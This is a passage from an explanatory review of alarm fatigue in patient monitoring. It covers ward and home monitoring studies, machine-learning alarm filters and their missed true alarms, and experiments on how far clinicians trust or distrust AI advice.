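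### What happened when wards tried it

Ward systems produce far fewer alerts per patient than intensive care systems do, but each ward nurse looks after more patients and may be several rooms away. In *Feasibility of continuous monitoring of vital signs in surgical patients* (2021), Leenen, Dijkman and colleagues gave 30 Dutch patients a chest patch called SensiumVitals after abdominal surgery. The system measured heart rate, breathing rate and temperature every two minutes, with a 14-minute delay before any physiological alert.

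The system still sent 972 alerts, a median of 4.5 per patient per day. Of these, 878 were technical and 94 were physiological. According to Dong and Yang, two reviewers later judged the 94 physiological alerts using the patient's condition, the nurses' warning scores and the electronic record. They classed 33 as true and 41 as false, and could not decide on the other 20. The share of true alerts is usually given as 35%, but it could be as high as 56% if all 20 undecided alerts were true. The 33 true alerts were 3.4% of all alerts that reached the nurses' phones.

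Many of the 878 technical alerts probably came from a real loss of signal, so it would be a mistake to call them false. These alerts are needed to protect against silent failure, but if a hospital sends them all to nurses, the physiological alerts become hard to notice. Sending the technical alerts to a technician first would spare the nurses most of them.

The nurses rated the system's usefulness at 3.5 out of 7. The same group later tried monitoring with no alarms (Leenen, Rasing and colleagues, 2022, *Feasibility of wireless continuous monitoring of vital signs without using alarms*). Nurses documented the trend reviews that replaced the alarms in 80.5% of shifts, according to Dong and Yang, so about one shift in five had no recorded review.

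*Comparing Continuous with Periodic Vital Sign Scoring for Clinical Deterioration* (Peelen, Eddahchouri and colleagues, 2023) shows how low prevalence affects a more sophisticated system. Patients in 1,529 admissions to two Dutch wards wore a wrist monitor that recorded vital signs every minute. The team later ran the recordings through the Visensia Safety Index, a commercial algorithm that compares the combination of vital signs with a database of normal values. They also counted warnings from the early warning score that nurses calculated at their usual checks. A warning counted as successful if an escalation followed, meaning a rapid response call, an unplanned transfer to intensive care, emergency surgery or death.

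There were 106 escalations. The algorithm gave 8,784 warnings, of which 58 were correct, a positive predictive value of 0.007. Staff would have had to evaluate 152 warnings to find one true case. The nurses' score gave 1,126 warnings and detected 54 escalations, or one for every 21 warnings. The algorithm detected four more escalations but gave 7,658 more warnings, and a difference of four escalations could easily be chance.

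Peelen and colleagues divided the continuous recordings into 33,604 periods, only 0.3% of which ended in an escalation. At that rate, the formula gives a PPV below 1% for a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 74%. Raising the specificity to 95% would still have given only about 3%. Repeated checking of each patient also accounted for much of the alarm burden. *Exploring the Relationship Between Continuously Monitored Vital Signs, Clinical Deterioration* (2025), a study of the same patients, found that the algorithm was above its alert threshold in just 0.5% of monitored minutes, yet this produced about one warning per patient per day.

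The comparison is somewhat unfair to the algorithm. Staff treated patients according to the nurses' score, but they could also see the continuous readings. If a nurse noticed a problem early and fixed it, the algorithm's warning counted as false. The algorithm's correct warnings also came earlier, a median of 8.3 hours before the escalation compared with 5.2 for the nurses' score, though that difference was not statistically significant. But even if ten times as many of its warnings had been right, more than nine in ten would still have been false.

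Home monitoring gives similar results. *The Clinical Utility of Traditional and Machine Learning Alarms* (2026), a study funded by the monitoring company Biofourmis, covered 526 acutely ill patients receiving hospital care at home. It compared fixed limits, NEWS and a machine-learning model for detecting unusual patterns in heart rate, breathing and activity. The table shows the study's hourly alarm rates converted to daily rates.

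| System | Alerts per patient-day | PPV | What counted as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest patch on a surgical ward, physiological alerts (Leenen and colleagues) | about 0.4 | 35% | Two reviewers judged the alert correct |
| Visensia algorithm (Peelen and colleagues) | 0.99 | 0.7% | An escalation followed |
| Nurses' warning score (Peelen and colleagues) | 0.13 | 4.8% | An escalation followed |
| Fixed limits at home | 3.2 | 7.3% | Staff changed the patient's care |
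| NEWS at home | 0.12 | 24.7% | Staff changed the patient's care |
| Machine learning at home | 0.77 | 18.1% | Staff changed the patient's care |

Much of the spread comes from differences in what each study counts as a true alert, shown in the last column. An alert that leads a doctor to adjust a drug counts as true in the home study and false in the Visensia study. The reduction in alerts in the home study is an improvement only if the system still finds the patients in trouble. In that study, the AUC for a combined measure of safety events was 0.56 for fixed limits, 0.58 for NEWS and 0.66 for machine learning, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

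### Do the usual limits mark danger?

All these systems assume that a reading outside the normal range is a bad sign. Guldager, Mølgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Vital signs during complication-free recovery after major surgery*, tested that assumption on 600 Danish patients aged 50 or over who wore monitors on the ward. The staff could not see the readings. Over the next 30 days, 277 had no complications and 323 had at least one. The team measured the longest unbroken time each patient spent outside each limit in the first three days.

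| Limit | No complications, median | Any complication, median |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation below 92% | 58 min | 40 min |
| Oxygen saturation below 88% | 9 min | 9 min |
| Oxygen saturation below 85% | 3 min | 3 min |
| More than 24 breaths a minute | 1 min | 1 min |
| Heart rate above 111 | 3 min | 1 min |

Patients who recovered smoothly spent at least as long outside the limits as patients who did not. The London trial's rule, an alert when saturation stays below 85% for 90 seconds, would have triggered at least one alert for more than half of the patients without complications. A longer delay would prevent only some false alarms, because a quarter of those patients had a stretch below 88% that lasted 31 minutes or more, and one in twenty had one that lasted almost two hours.

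The limits may still have some value. The team stopped counting a patient's readings once staff confirmed a complication, which left less time to record a long episode in those patients. Many of the complications may have had little to do with breathing or circulation, or may have started weeks later. The mean longest stretch with a heart rate above 111 was 25 minutes in patients with complications and 15 minutes in those without, so a minority of the first group probably had very long episodes, which the medians would not show.

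The results suggest that one vital sign crossing a limit for a few minutes is a poor predictor of how an operation will turn out. Guldager and colleagues rightly warn against concluding that short dips are safe for any particular patient. Three minutes with oxygen saturation below 85% could be a harmless pause in breathing during sleep or the start of morphine poisoning, and staff cannot tell which from the limit alone.

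### How alarm fatigue might work

The international standard for medical alarms describes alarm fatigue by its result, a response that is "delayed, inadequate, inappropriate, or absent". Several mechanisms could produce that result, and they require different remedies.

People may learn how often an alarm is right and respond to it about that often. In a 1995 laboratory experiment, Bliss and colleagues found that most participants' response rates followed the share of alarms that were true, which they called probability matching. The model in the first calculation catches 90% of deteriorations, but only 15% of its alerts are true. If nurses responded to 15% of its alerts and could not tell true ones from false ones, they would answer 15% of the true alerts, and only about 14% of the patients who deteriorated would get a visit because of the model.

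Nurses have more information than the people in that experiment, since they know their patients and can often see them from the door. Some also check alarms they expect to be false. For *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, Barry, Purdue and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 nurses, doctors and other clinicians in a cardiothoracic intensive care unit in November 2023. One nurse guessed that 85% of the alarms were false but felt "obligated by ethics to check every one of them."

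A second mechanism is the time it takes to check alarms. At two minutes a visit, the 86 daily false alerts on the 30-bed ward take up almost three hours of nursing time. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* puts the share of working time spent on alarms in intensive care at 35%. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) points out that nurses who look after several patients may also face alarms from two of them at once. A nurse who finishes giving one patient a drug before answering another's alarm responds late, but she may have made a sensible choice rather than become desensitised.

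Staff in the Swedish emergency departments described both mechanisms. One nurse compared the alarms to the boy who cried wolf, while others said that colleagues ignored alarms because they were busy. Staff also described a third problem: nobody was clearly responsible for responding. Everyone in the room could hear the alarms, and each person could assume that somebody else would go. Naming a responsible nurse might solve this, but reducing the number of alarms would not.

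Alarms can also mask one another. Two sounds of similar pitch are hard to tell apart, and a loud one can cover a quiet one. In Barry and colleagues' unit, staff had learned to recognise the tones and referred to alarms as red, yellow or blue, but one nurse said that when many sounded together "I can't think!" Masking can also happen inside the monitor. On the San Francisco monitors, prolonged artefact made the software suspend all detection of abnormal rhythms, including lethal ones, and sound a technical alarm. A nurse who mistook that alarm for another loose electrode and silenced it would have left the patient with no detection of abnormal rhythms.

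All 14 people interviewed in the cardiothoracic unit brought up alarm fatigue, and most used that term. This is a strong result for such a small study, although the interviewers were also there to observe how staff reacted to alarms, and the participants shared the same monitors and complaints. Many feared that a predictive model would add another source of noise. When asked how confident a model should be before it alerts them, they gave answers from 75% to almost 100%. If an event has a prevalence of 1%, a model with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of 99.7% for 75% of its alerts to be correct. About one in 11 alerts from the ward model that Churpek and colleagues tested was correct.

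### Does alarm fatigue delay help or cause deaths?

Johansson and colleagues measured how long staff took to confirm an alarm on the monitor. The median was 11 seconds for the most serious alarms and 132 seconds for less serious ones. Staff took one second longer to confirm a serious alarm for every 128 extra alarms an hour, and one second longer to confirm a less serious one for every 4.8 extra. At these rates, 100 more alarms an hour would delay confirmation of a serious alarm by less than a second and of a less serious one by about 21 seconds.

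This is an association, and it has another obvious explanation. Hours with many alarms also have many sick patients, so staff would be slower even if the alarms had no effect on their attention. Confirming an alarm also means pressing a button, and the study's data don't show whether the alarm was true or whether anyone treated the patient. The study's most useful finding may be that the response to serious alarms changed little. Some of the staff interviewed believed that they and their colleagues still reacted fast to serious alarms, and the timings support this.

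The evidence on deaths comes mainly from investigations and incident reports. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit recalled hearing. US federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue, which they concluded had contributed to the death. That is a reasonable reading, but staff might also not recall hearing an alarm because they were out of earshot or the volume was low.

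National totals have the same weakness. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* attributes 237 deaths between 2002 and 2004 to neglected alarms, citing the FDA, and mentions 73 alarm-related deaths in four months of 2010. "Alarm-related" could also describe deaths in which someone had switched the alarm off, set it to the wrong limit or never connected it to a speaker. The totals show that patients die when alarms fail to bring help, but not how many would have lived if the monitors had been quieter. Measuring that would require a trial that reduces alarms on randomly chosen units and times how quickly staff reach patients with true alarms.

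## Can machine learning remove false alarms without hiding true ones?

Any method that reduces alarms can also suppress the alarm for a real emergency. The methods range from a ten-second delay to neural networks trained on thousands of labelled alarms. In tests on recorded data, the better networks suppress roughly 1% to 8% of true alarms.

### Delays, limits and second signals

The simplest method is to lengthen the delay before an alarm sounds. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that ten extra seconds would remove up to 42% of low-oxygen alarms and 55% of slow-pulse alarms. Lowering the alarm limits as well, from 90% to 88% saturation and from 40 to 35 beats a minute, would raise those figures to 55% and 97%. These are maximums, because the unit's data do not show which readings would have kept falling.

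A persistence rule waits for a set number of abnormal beats, rather than seconds, before raising an alarm. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* (2026) describes a wearable ECG, fitted with a motion sensor, that would wrongly flag about 4,700 heartbeats a day. Requiring five abnormal beats in a row would cut that by an estimated 90%, which still leaves several hundred false flags per patient each day. Staff can at least work out in advance what these rules will miss. For example, a ten-second delay misses a nine-second pause in the heartbeat, and a five-beat rule misses a run of four abnormal beats.

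Nurses can also set alarm limits to suit each patient. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) cites a US study in which changing the heart-rate and breathing limits by 15% cut non-actionable alarms by 43% without compromising safety. Such a change would have quietened the alarms for the San Francisco patient whose heart rate sat just above the limit for six days. The risk is that a limit loosened for a harmless reason will still be loose if the patient later develops a dangerous problem.

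Software can also check an ECG alarm against the pulse wave from the finger, though comparing signals takes more computation. *Multi-Sensor Fusion for False-Alarm Reduction by Timed Electromechanical Corroboration* (Fu, Raffaele and Pillai, 2026) applies this idea to wearables by pairing the ECG with sensors that pick up the heart's movement or sound. In the first 40 seconds, the software measures how long after each electrical spike the wearer's heart contracts. It then accepts a spike only if a contraction follows within 40 milliseconds of the expected time.

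The test used recordings of healthy volunteers, with fake heartbeats inserted into the ECG. An ECG detector alone accepted almost all the fakes. With the software set to keep 95% of true beats, adding a chest vibration sensor let 12.3% of the fakes through in 40 volunteers at rest, and the best pair of sensors let through 6.2%. In another group during exercise, a heart-sound sensor let through 34.8%. Reading the mechanical signal 20 seconds late removed the benefit, which is good evidence that the benefit depends on timing and not just on having a second active signal.

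The test was easier than real use because the fakes disturbed only the ECG, while real movement can disturb every sensor at once. When Fu and colleagues added a matching disturbance to all the sensors, about 97% of the fakes got past the method. Losing 5% of true beats is also a lot, about four a minute at a normal pulse, and other software could mistake the gaps for pauses in the heartbeat. More fundamentally, a rule that accepts a beat only if there is a contraction could reject ventricular fibrillation, which kills within minutes, and Fu and colleagues did not test this with any of the recordings.

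### The PhysioNet challenge of 2015

Most research on alarm classifiers stems from a public competition run by PhysioNet, an archive of medical recordings, and the conference Computing in Cardiology. For the competition, described in *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015*, Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015) collected 1,250 intensive-care alarms from four hospitals in the United States and Europe. Each alarm was for one of five life-threatening rhythms: no heartbeat, an extremely slow one, an extremely fast one, ventricular tachycardia, or ventricular fibrillation or flutter. At least two experts reviewed every alarm, and two-thirds of the reviewers had to agree on whether it was true.

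Teams built their programs on 750 labelled alarms, and the organisers scored them on 500 hidden ones, of which 157 were true. In the real-time event, a program had only the five minutes of signal before the alarm. In the retrospective event, it also had the next 30 seconds. The score was:

Score = 100 × (TP + TN) ÷ (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of true alarms the program keeps, and TN (true negatives) is the number of false alarms it suppresses. FP (false positives) is the number of false alarms it keeps, and FN (false negatives) is the number of true alarms it suppresses. Each suppressed true alarm counts five times. A program that suppressed nothing would have scored 31.

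Plesinger and colleagues won the real-time event with a score of 81.39. Their program removed 88% of the false alarms and kept 92% of the true ones, so it suppressed about 13 of the 157 real emergencies. Fallet and colleagues won the retrospective event with a score of 85.04, removing 80% of the false alarms and keeping 99% of the true ones. Their real-time entry had kept only 94% of the true alarms, so half a minute of extra signal prevented most of the dangerous suppressions. Au-Yeung and colleagues later reached 83.08 in *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* (2019). A 2026 paper still lists that as the highest published score, presumably for the real-time task.

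The challenge left out one of the main causes of alarm fatigue, the patient who sets off thousands of alarms. According to its website, *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU*, it used at most three alarms of each type from any patient, at least five minutes apart. The organisers thought it might be dangerous to let a program use earlier alarms to judge later ones, because one mistake could lead to another. The scores therefore don't measure how well a program would handle such a patient.

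### What newer classifiers achieve

Ventricular tachycardia alarms were the hardest for the best 2015 entries to classify. VTaC, a larger successor dataset, contains 5,037 of these alarms from three US hospitals. *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu, 2026) reports a real-time score of 85.08 on VTaC, about five points above the previous best. This score is not directly comparable with the 2015 scores because the alarms are different.

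During training, their network also has to reconstruct the patient's blood pressure wave using a simple physical model of the arteries. An electrical artefact on the ECG has no matching pressure wave, so a network that mistakes the artefact for a heartbeat reconstructs the wave badly. The network handles missing signals better than corrupted ones. Removing the arterial pressure signal lowered its score by 1.3 points, while replacing the signal with noise lowered the score by 5.0. A hospital might therefore do better to discard a poor signal than to give it to the network.

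Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, describe a program that can keep an alarm, suppress it or defer it for review. They set a statistical limit on its errors, so that with 95% confidence no more than 5% of the suppressed alarms are genuine. The share of genuine alarms that the program suppresses is a different quantity, and it matters more to patients. In a larger set of tests, the program suppressed 105 of 4,323 genuine alarms, or 2.4%, under the 5% limit. Doubling the limit to 10% raised the number to 690, or 16%.

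Such guarantees need a lot of labelled data. Syed and Yasaei had 1,555 labelled alarms, but they estimate that they would have needed about 4,000 for the 5% limit to hold in every test run with the large set of candidate rules they first chose. The guarantee also covers only the average patient. Among suppressed alarms from patients with no usable pulse signal, 7.5% were genuine, compared with 2.9% when all the signals were present. Finally, the guarantee assumes that alarms are independent, although many come from the same recording.

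A respectable AUC can hide a dangerous filter. Ramachandran (2026), in *SigmaMedStat*, used the 498 public challenge recordings that had four complete signals. The program splits the last minute before each alarm into six pieces, turns each piece into an image of the signal's frequencies, and has a neural network read the images in order. The idea is that real rhythms develop over several seconds while artefacts start abruptly. The AUC was 0.82, but the program suppressed 65 of the 158 true alarms. By the challenge's formula it would score about 50:

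100 × (93 + 288) ÷ (93 + 288 + 52 + 5 × 65) = 50.3

The comparison with the 2015 winner's 81 is rough, since the recordings differ and Ramachandran did not tune the cutoff for this score. Ramachandran accepts that the program is not good enough to use alone. Deferring uncertain cases to a person would not solve the problem, because the program was more than 80% confident in 85 of its 117 errors. It did worst on alarms for a stopped heart, which looks much like a disconnected sensor.

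### Teams of software agents

Some newer designs try to weigh the context of an alert as a clinician would. *Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) describes a system for monitoring patients at home. One component combines sensor readings with the medical record and the patient's own reports, and tags every value with its origin. The tags are meant to keep values guessed by a language model from contributing to a decision to suppress an alert. Six specialist agents then look for explanations for the alert, such as a loose probe, exercise, or a lung disease that makes low oxygen normal for that patient. A final agent settles any disagreement among them.

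The system suppressed 82 of 98 synthetic cases. All 98 were false alarms, so a program that suppressed everything would have got a perfect result, and the test could not measure how many true alarms the system would hide. The test also provides little evidence about language models, because the agents in the tested version followed fixed rules. The system did worse when explanations overlapped. It suppressed 21 of 30 cases that the final agent had to settle, and none of the three that combined a probe problem with a medical condition. Misro and colleagues plan to test it next on 200 real cases.

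| System | Tested on | False alarms removed | True alarms hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 real-time winner | 500 recorded patient alarms | 88% | 8% |
| Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues | 482 recorded patient alarms | about 87% | 4% |
| Syed and Yasaei, 5% limit | The same 482 alarms | 75% | 1.5% |
| SigmaMedStat (Ramachandran) | 498 recorded patient alarms | 85% | 41% |
| Timed contraction check (Fu and colleagues) | Volunteers' recordings with fake beats added | 94% of fake beats | 5% of true beats |
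| Veritas-RPM (Misro and colleagues) | 98 synthetic cases | 84% | Not tested |

None of these systems was connected to a live patient, so no nurse's response depended on them.

### When is a filtered ward safer?

Suppose a hospital's monitors produce 10,000 alarms, of which 1,000 are true. A cautious filter removes 70% of the false alarms and 2% of the true ones, while an aggressive filter removes 90% of the false alarms and 20% of the true ones.

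| | No filter | Cautious filter | Aggressive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms staff see | 10,000 | 3,680 | 1,700 |
| Share that are true | 10% | 27% | 47% |
| Real events hidden | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| Challenge score | 10 | 72 | 82 |

The aggressive filter scores higher although it hides ten times as many real events. When false alarms outnumber true ones by nine to one, a fivefold penalty is too small to protect patients, so a hospital that chose its filter by this score could choose the more dangerous one.

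The cautious filter is safer than no filter if staff respond in time to more of the 980 true alarms it lets through than they would to all 1,000 without it. A unit that responds in time to 80% of true alarms without the filter would need to reach only about 82% with it. A unit that already responds in time to more than 98% cannot gain, because even a perfect response to the remaining 980 alarms would reach fewer patients.

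The evidence on how staff respond is mixed. If the share of alarms nurses answered matched the share that were true, as it did for people in the 1995 laboratory experiment, they would answer 100 true alarms without the filter and about 261 with it. But Johansson and colleagues found that Swedish staff confirmed the most serious alarms almost as quickly in busy hours as in quiet ones, so a filter could do little to improve those responses. The case for filtering is therefore stronger for moderately urgent alarms than for alarms that signal a stopped heart.

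This calculation also treats all events as equal, but twenty hidden runs of a fast rhythm that end by themselves matter less than one hidden cardiac arrest. Staff would also learn of some hidden events another way, for example when the patient's blood pressure fell and set off a different alarm. A hospital would need to time the response to every true alarm, including the hidden ones, with and without the filter, and record how serious each event was.

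People miss events too, so a filter can help without being perfect. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (2025) compared an AI model with technicians on recordings from 14,606 patients. The model missed critical rhythm problems in 3.2 patients per 1,000 and the technicians in 44.3. That is strong evidence for using AI to read long recordings, but it does not show how a bedside filter would compare with a nurse who can look at the patient.

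### Filters already in use

AI already suppresses alerts from implanted heart monitors, small devices under the skin that record the heart's rhythm for up to three years. Medtronic's AccuRhythm software checks episodes that the implant has identified as atrial fibrillation or a pause. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* (2025), a study of 140 US clinics, explains that the software then removes episodes it classifies as false from the clinician's view. Medtronic (2023) reported 88% fewer false alerts for atrial fibrillation in 16,301 patients, with 99% of the true ones kept.

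Other filters for implants have similar results. *Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm* (2024) found that one filter removed 215 of 283 false alerts and 7 of 516 true ones. In *Atrial fibrillation detection performance of an insertable cardiac monitor*, patients also wore a separate ECG recorder as an independent check, and the filter kept every true detection. But clinics usually review these alerts hours or days later, so the results do not apply to alarms that need a nurse within a minute.

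On hospital wards, the prospective evidence concerns methods simpler than machine learning. *Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities* (2024) describes a pilot with 736 neurology and neurosurgery patients. Staff adjusted alarm limits and delays over four rounds until there were about 2.3 alarms per patient per day. Rapid response calls fell compared with the five months before the hospital introduced the monitoring system. Unplanned deaths and transfers to intensive care also fell, but by amounts that could be due to chance. Because the hospital introduced the monitors and the adjusted alarms together, the pilot cannot show that fewer alarms were safe.

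No randomised trial seems to have tested a machine-learning filter that silences bedside alarms. Bispebjerg Hospital's *Alert Burden When Monitoring Patients at Home (WARD-HOME I)* compares filtered with unfiltered alerts in a single group of 110 Danish patients, so it cannot show whether filtering changes what happens to them. Hospitals could find out with a trial like *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, which randomly assigned 18 wards to reduce or eliminate their falls alarms and counted the falls.

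### Why a suppressed alarm is hard to audit

A nurse who answers a false alarm can see that the patient is well and report the fault, but when a filter suppresses a true alarm, no one comes to check. If the patient recovers, no one learns that the filter was wrong, and if the patient collapses later, staff learn of the error only if they connect the collapse with an alarm that never sounded. Developers who train the next version of the filter on alarms that staff have checked will also have no examples of the ones the current version hid.

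Outsiders who suspect that a device missed an event may be unable to establish whether it did. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found at least 16 reports to the FDA that Medtronic's AI-assisted implants had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. None mentioned an injury. The company reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It blamed some of the others on how data were displayed, but declined to explain every case fully.

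A hospital can make errors easier to find by storing every suppressed alarm with its signals and the filter's score. Investigators would also need these records after a death. A small random sample would reveal few errors. The cautious filter suppresses 6,320 alarms, of which 20 are true. If experts reviewed 300 at random, they would expect to find one true alarm and would have almost a 40% chance of finding none. They would need to review about 3,200 to find ten. Reviewing mainly the alarms with the least certain scores would take less work, but it would miss high-confidence errors like SigmaMedStat's.

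### Delaying, downgrading or ranking alarms

If a design keeps the alarm in some form, staff have a chance to correct the software. A short delay gives the filter more signal to analyze, as the retrospective event in 2015 showed, but it also makes patients with real emergencies wait. The monitoring standard at the time required an alarm within ten seconds of the event, and Clifford and colleagues suggested reconsidering that limit. One compromise is to sound an alarm at once if the filter rates it as likely to be true, and to hold only doubtful alarms for 30 seconds. Alarms that are still doubtful after that should sound.

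Partovi (2026), in *From alarm fatigue to intelligent intervention*, imagines an AI agent that uses the delay to fix the problem. When the agent detects on camera that a patient's finger probe has slipped, it asks her to adjust the probe. It calls the nurse only if the reading does not recover or the risk looks higher. Partovi, an executive at Philips, presents this as a future possibility and gives no test results. The patient would have to be awake and able to respond, so a confused or sedated patient would need a nurse straight away.

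Downgrading turns a loud alarm into a quieter one or a message on the screen. This keeps information that silencing would lose, since a "false" alarm can still point to a real problem. *SL-S4Wave* (2026) shows a ventricular tachycardia alarm that experts labelled false because the patient was actually in atrial fibrillation. *Alarm Management in Intensive Care* (2024) found that nurses and doctors also used alarms to follow how a patient was doing, even when those alarms needed no action. But the same staff mostly paused or ignored any alarm that was not red, so a true alarm downgraded from red to yellow might get no more attention than a silenced one.

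Ranking keeps every alert and puts the most worrying at the top of a list. It suits home monitoring and implant clinics, where staff work through a queue and can review the lower entries later. At the bedside, it helps mainly when several patients need the same nurse, and it does not make the ward quieter unless the hospital also silences the low-ranked alarms. The hospital then has to decide how long a silent alarm can wait before someone must check it.

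## Do clinicians trust a model's output too much or too little?

A clinician can follow wrong advice or ignore right advice. Clinicians may also check a patient less often because the system has raised no alert, an error that is harder to see. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to rely on the absence of an alert, despite other evidence. In an example from *Deciding with the machine*, a novice delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because "the system did not flag anything". In its example of the opposite error, a nurse who has seen dozens of false sepsis alerts dismisses the next one by reflex.

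Relying on the absence of an alert is tempting because patients usually don't deteriorate on days without one. In the earlier example of 1,000 patient-days, the software caught 12 of 20 deteriorations. It sent no alert on 939 days, and the patient deteriorated on 8 of them. A nurse who felt reassured whenever she got no alert would be right on 99% of those days, but the 8 exceptions make up 40% of all deteriorations. Hospitals are also unlikely to find this error in their data, because nobody records a visit that a nurse decided not to make.

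### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the experiment closest to patient monitoring. In it, 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patients remotely and rated their concern about each one from 0 to 10. The screen always showed vital signs, laboratory results and demographics. In some conditions it also showed a predicted chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, notes marking the relevant data, or both.

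Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, and the most inaccurate ones reduced it by more than 100%. The university's account does not define these percentages, but good performance meant more concern for emergency patients than for stable ones, so a fall of over 100% probably means that participants worried more about the stable patients. The evidence against the wrong predictions was on the same screen. The study included only 12 licensed nurses, so it is weak evidence about experienced staff. Participants also could not go and look at the patient.

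*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) reports a similar pattern in an earlier experiment on diagnosis. In that experiment, 457 US hospital clinicians read written cases of acute respiratory failure and identified the cause. Without help, they were right 73% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) cites another experiment in which 223 doctors and nurses assessed wounds for maceration (skin softened by moisture). Correct advice multiplied the odds of a correct answer by ten, while wrong advice made the answers less accurate.

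The largest losses in accuracy come from imaging. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. A 2025 radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found a much smaller loss. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, or by 9.6 among students. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may have protected them.

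These imaging results may not apply to a ward. A radiologist has only the image the software analysed, while a nurse can take a new measurement or talk to the patient. Ten correct suggestions in a row also build more trust than ward alerts usually do, since most ward alerts are false. The experiments may therefore overstate how readily nurses follow alerts. They may be a better guide to how nurses respond when no alert sounds, because the absence of an alert is almost always correct, but none of the experiments tested this directly.

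Evidence of too little trust is harder to interpret, because ignoring advice is a mistake only when the advice is right. A nurse who ignored the Dutch ward algorithm that gave 152 warnings for each true case would seldom have been wrong. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which tested decision support for trauma resuscitation, 12 participants ignored the AI's recommendations. Several thought the advice lacked nuance, and one surgeon objected that many such decisions rest on "values and not data". Participants worried less about software that only summarised the patient's findings. *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* uses the term "technology bias" for resistance to a tool because it is new or because colleagues prefer the old way.

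Researchers also can't count every unanswered alert as distrust. In a Danish trial (covered in the next section), nurses documented no response to alerts for some patients, but they may have been busy or may have acted without writing it down.

### Trusting the right advice

Tajima's simulation includes a formula for the errors that a clinician and a model make together:

error = R × (1 − A) + (1 − R) × (1 − p)

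R is the share of advice that the clinician follows, A is the model's accuracy, and p is the clinician's accuracy when deciding alone. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and the nurse 80%. If she follows 85% of the advice, her error rate is 0.85 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.20, or 11.5%, compared with 10% if she always followed the model. The formula is a weighted average, so it can never give a lower error rate than the more accurate of the two would have alone.

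This version assumes that the nurse is equally likely to follow right and wrong advice. Suppose instead that she follows 90% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong, which is still 85% overall, and that her own judgement is equally good whether the advice is right or wrong.

| How the nurse uses the advice | Errors per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Ignores all of it | 200 |
| Follows 85%, regardless of whether it is right | 115 |
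| Follows all of it | 100 |
| Follows 90% of right advice and 40% of wrong | 70 |

The nurses in the second and last rows accept the model's advice equally often, but the nurse in the last row makes over a third fewer errors. A hospital that measures only how often staff accept the advice would miss this difference. It needs to measure acceptance separately for right and wrong advice, as the experiments did.

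### Do explanations, confidence scores or training help?

The experiments give little support for the idea that explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice by letting them see when the reasons are poor. In the Ohio State study, the notes on the data had very little effect on participants' concern, even when the notes did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, said its presence "swept everything else away". Jabbour and colleagues found that the harm from the biased model was 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

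Explanations may still save nurses time, even if they do nothing to correct misplaced trust. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, said in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that alerts from one wearable sensor were vague, reporting a change in vital signs without specifics. If an alert names the falling measurement, the nurse knows what to check first.

Information about a model's accuracy has a modest effect on how often people agree with it. In one online experiment that Tajima cites, members of the public used software to predict the outcomes of speed dates. They agreed with it about 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate, and 82% when told it was 95% accurate. In another, agreement was 64% with a model that was right half the time and 66% with one that was right 80% of the time. Nurses have more knowledge and more at stake than these volunteers,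 so the figures are only suggestive. Tajima's main estimate is that a model needs about 89% accuracy to keep novice nurses' errors on complex tasks below 10%. Hospitals should not treat this as a standard, because it relies on the speed-dating data and assumes that the nurses make no mistakes of their own.

A confidence score for each patient could be more useful than one figure for the whole model, but only if low scores mark the errors. Most of the mistakes made by SigmaMedStat, the alarm filter described earlier, had confidence scores above 80%. In those cases, staff who trusted the scores would have been misled more often than staff who ignored them.

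None of these experiments tested a training course. Experience helped the radiologists, but even the most experienced rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. That study began with ten correct suggestions, which can build misplaced trust. A hospital could have the same effect on its staff if it demonstrates a new system only on its successes, and practice cases that include known errors might work better. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, interviewees of every profession and level of seniority agreed that the workforce was underprepared. One wanted to know at least what data a model had learned from and what it could not do.

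### What nurses describe

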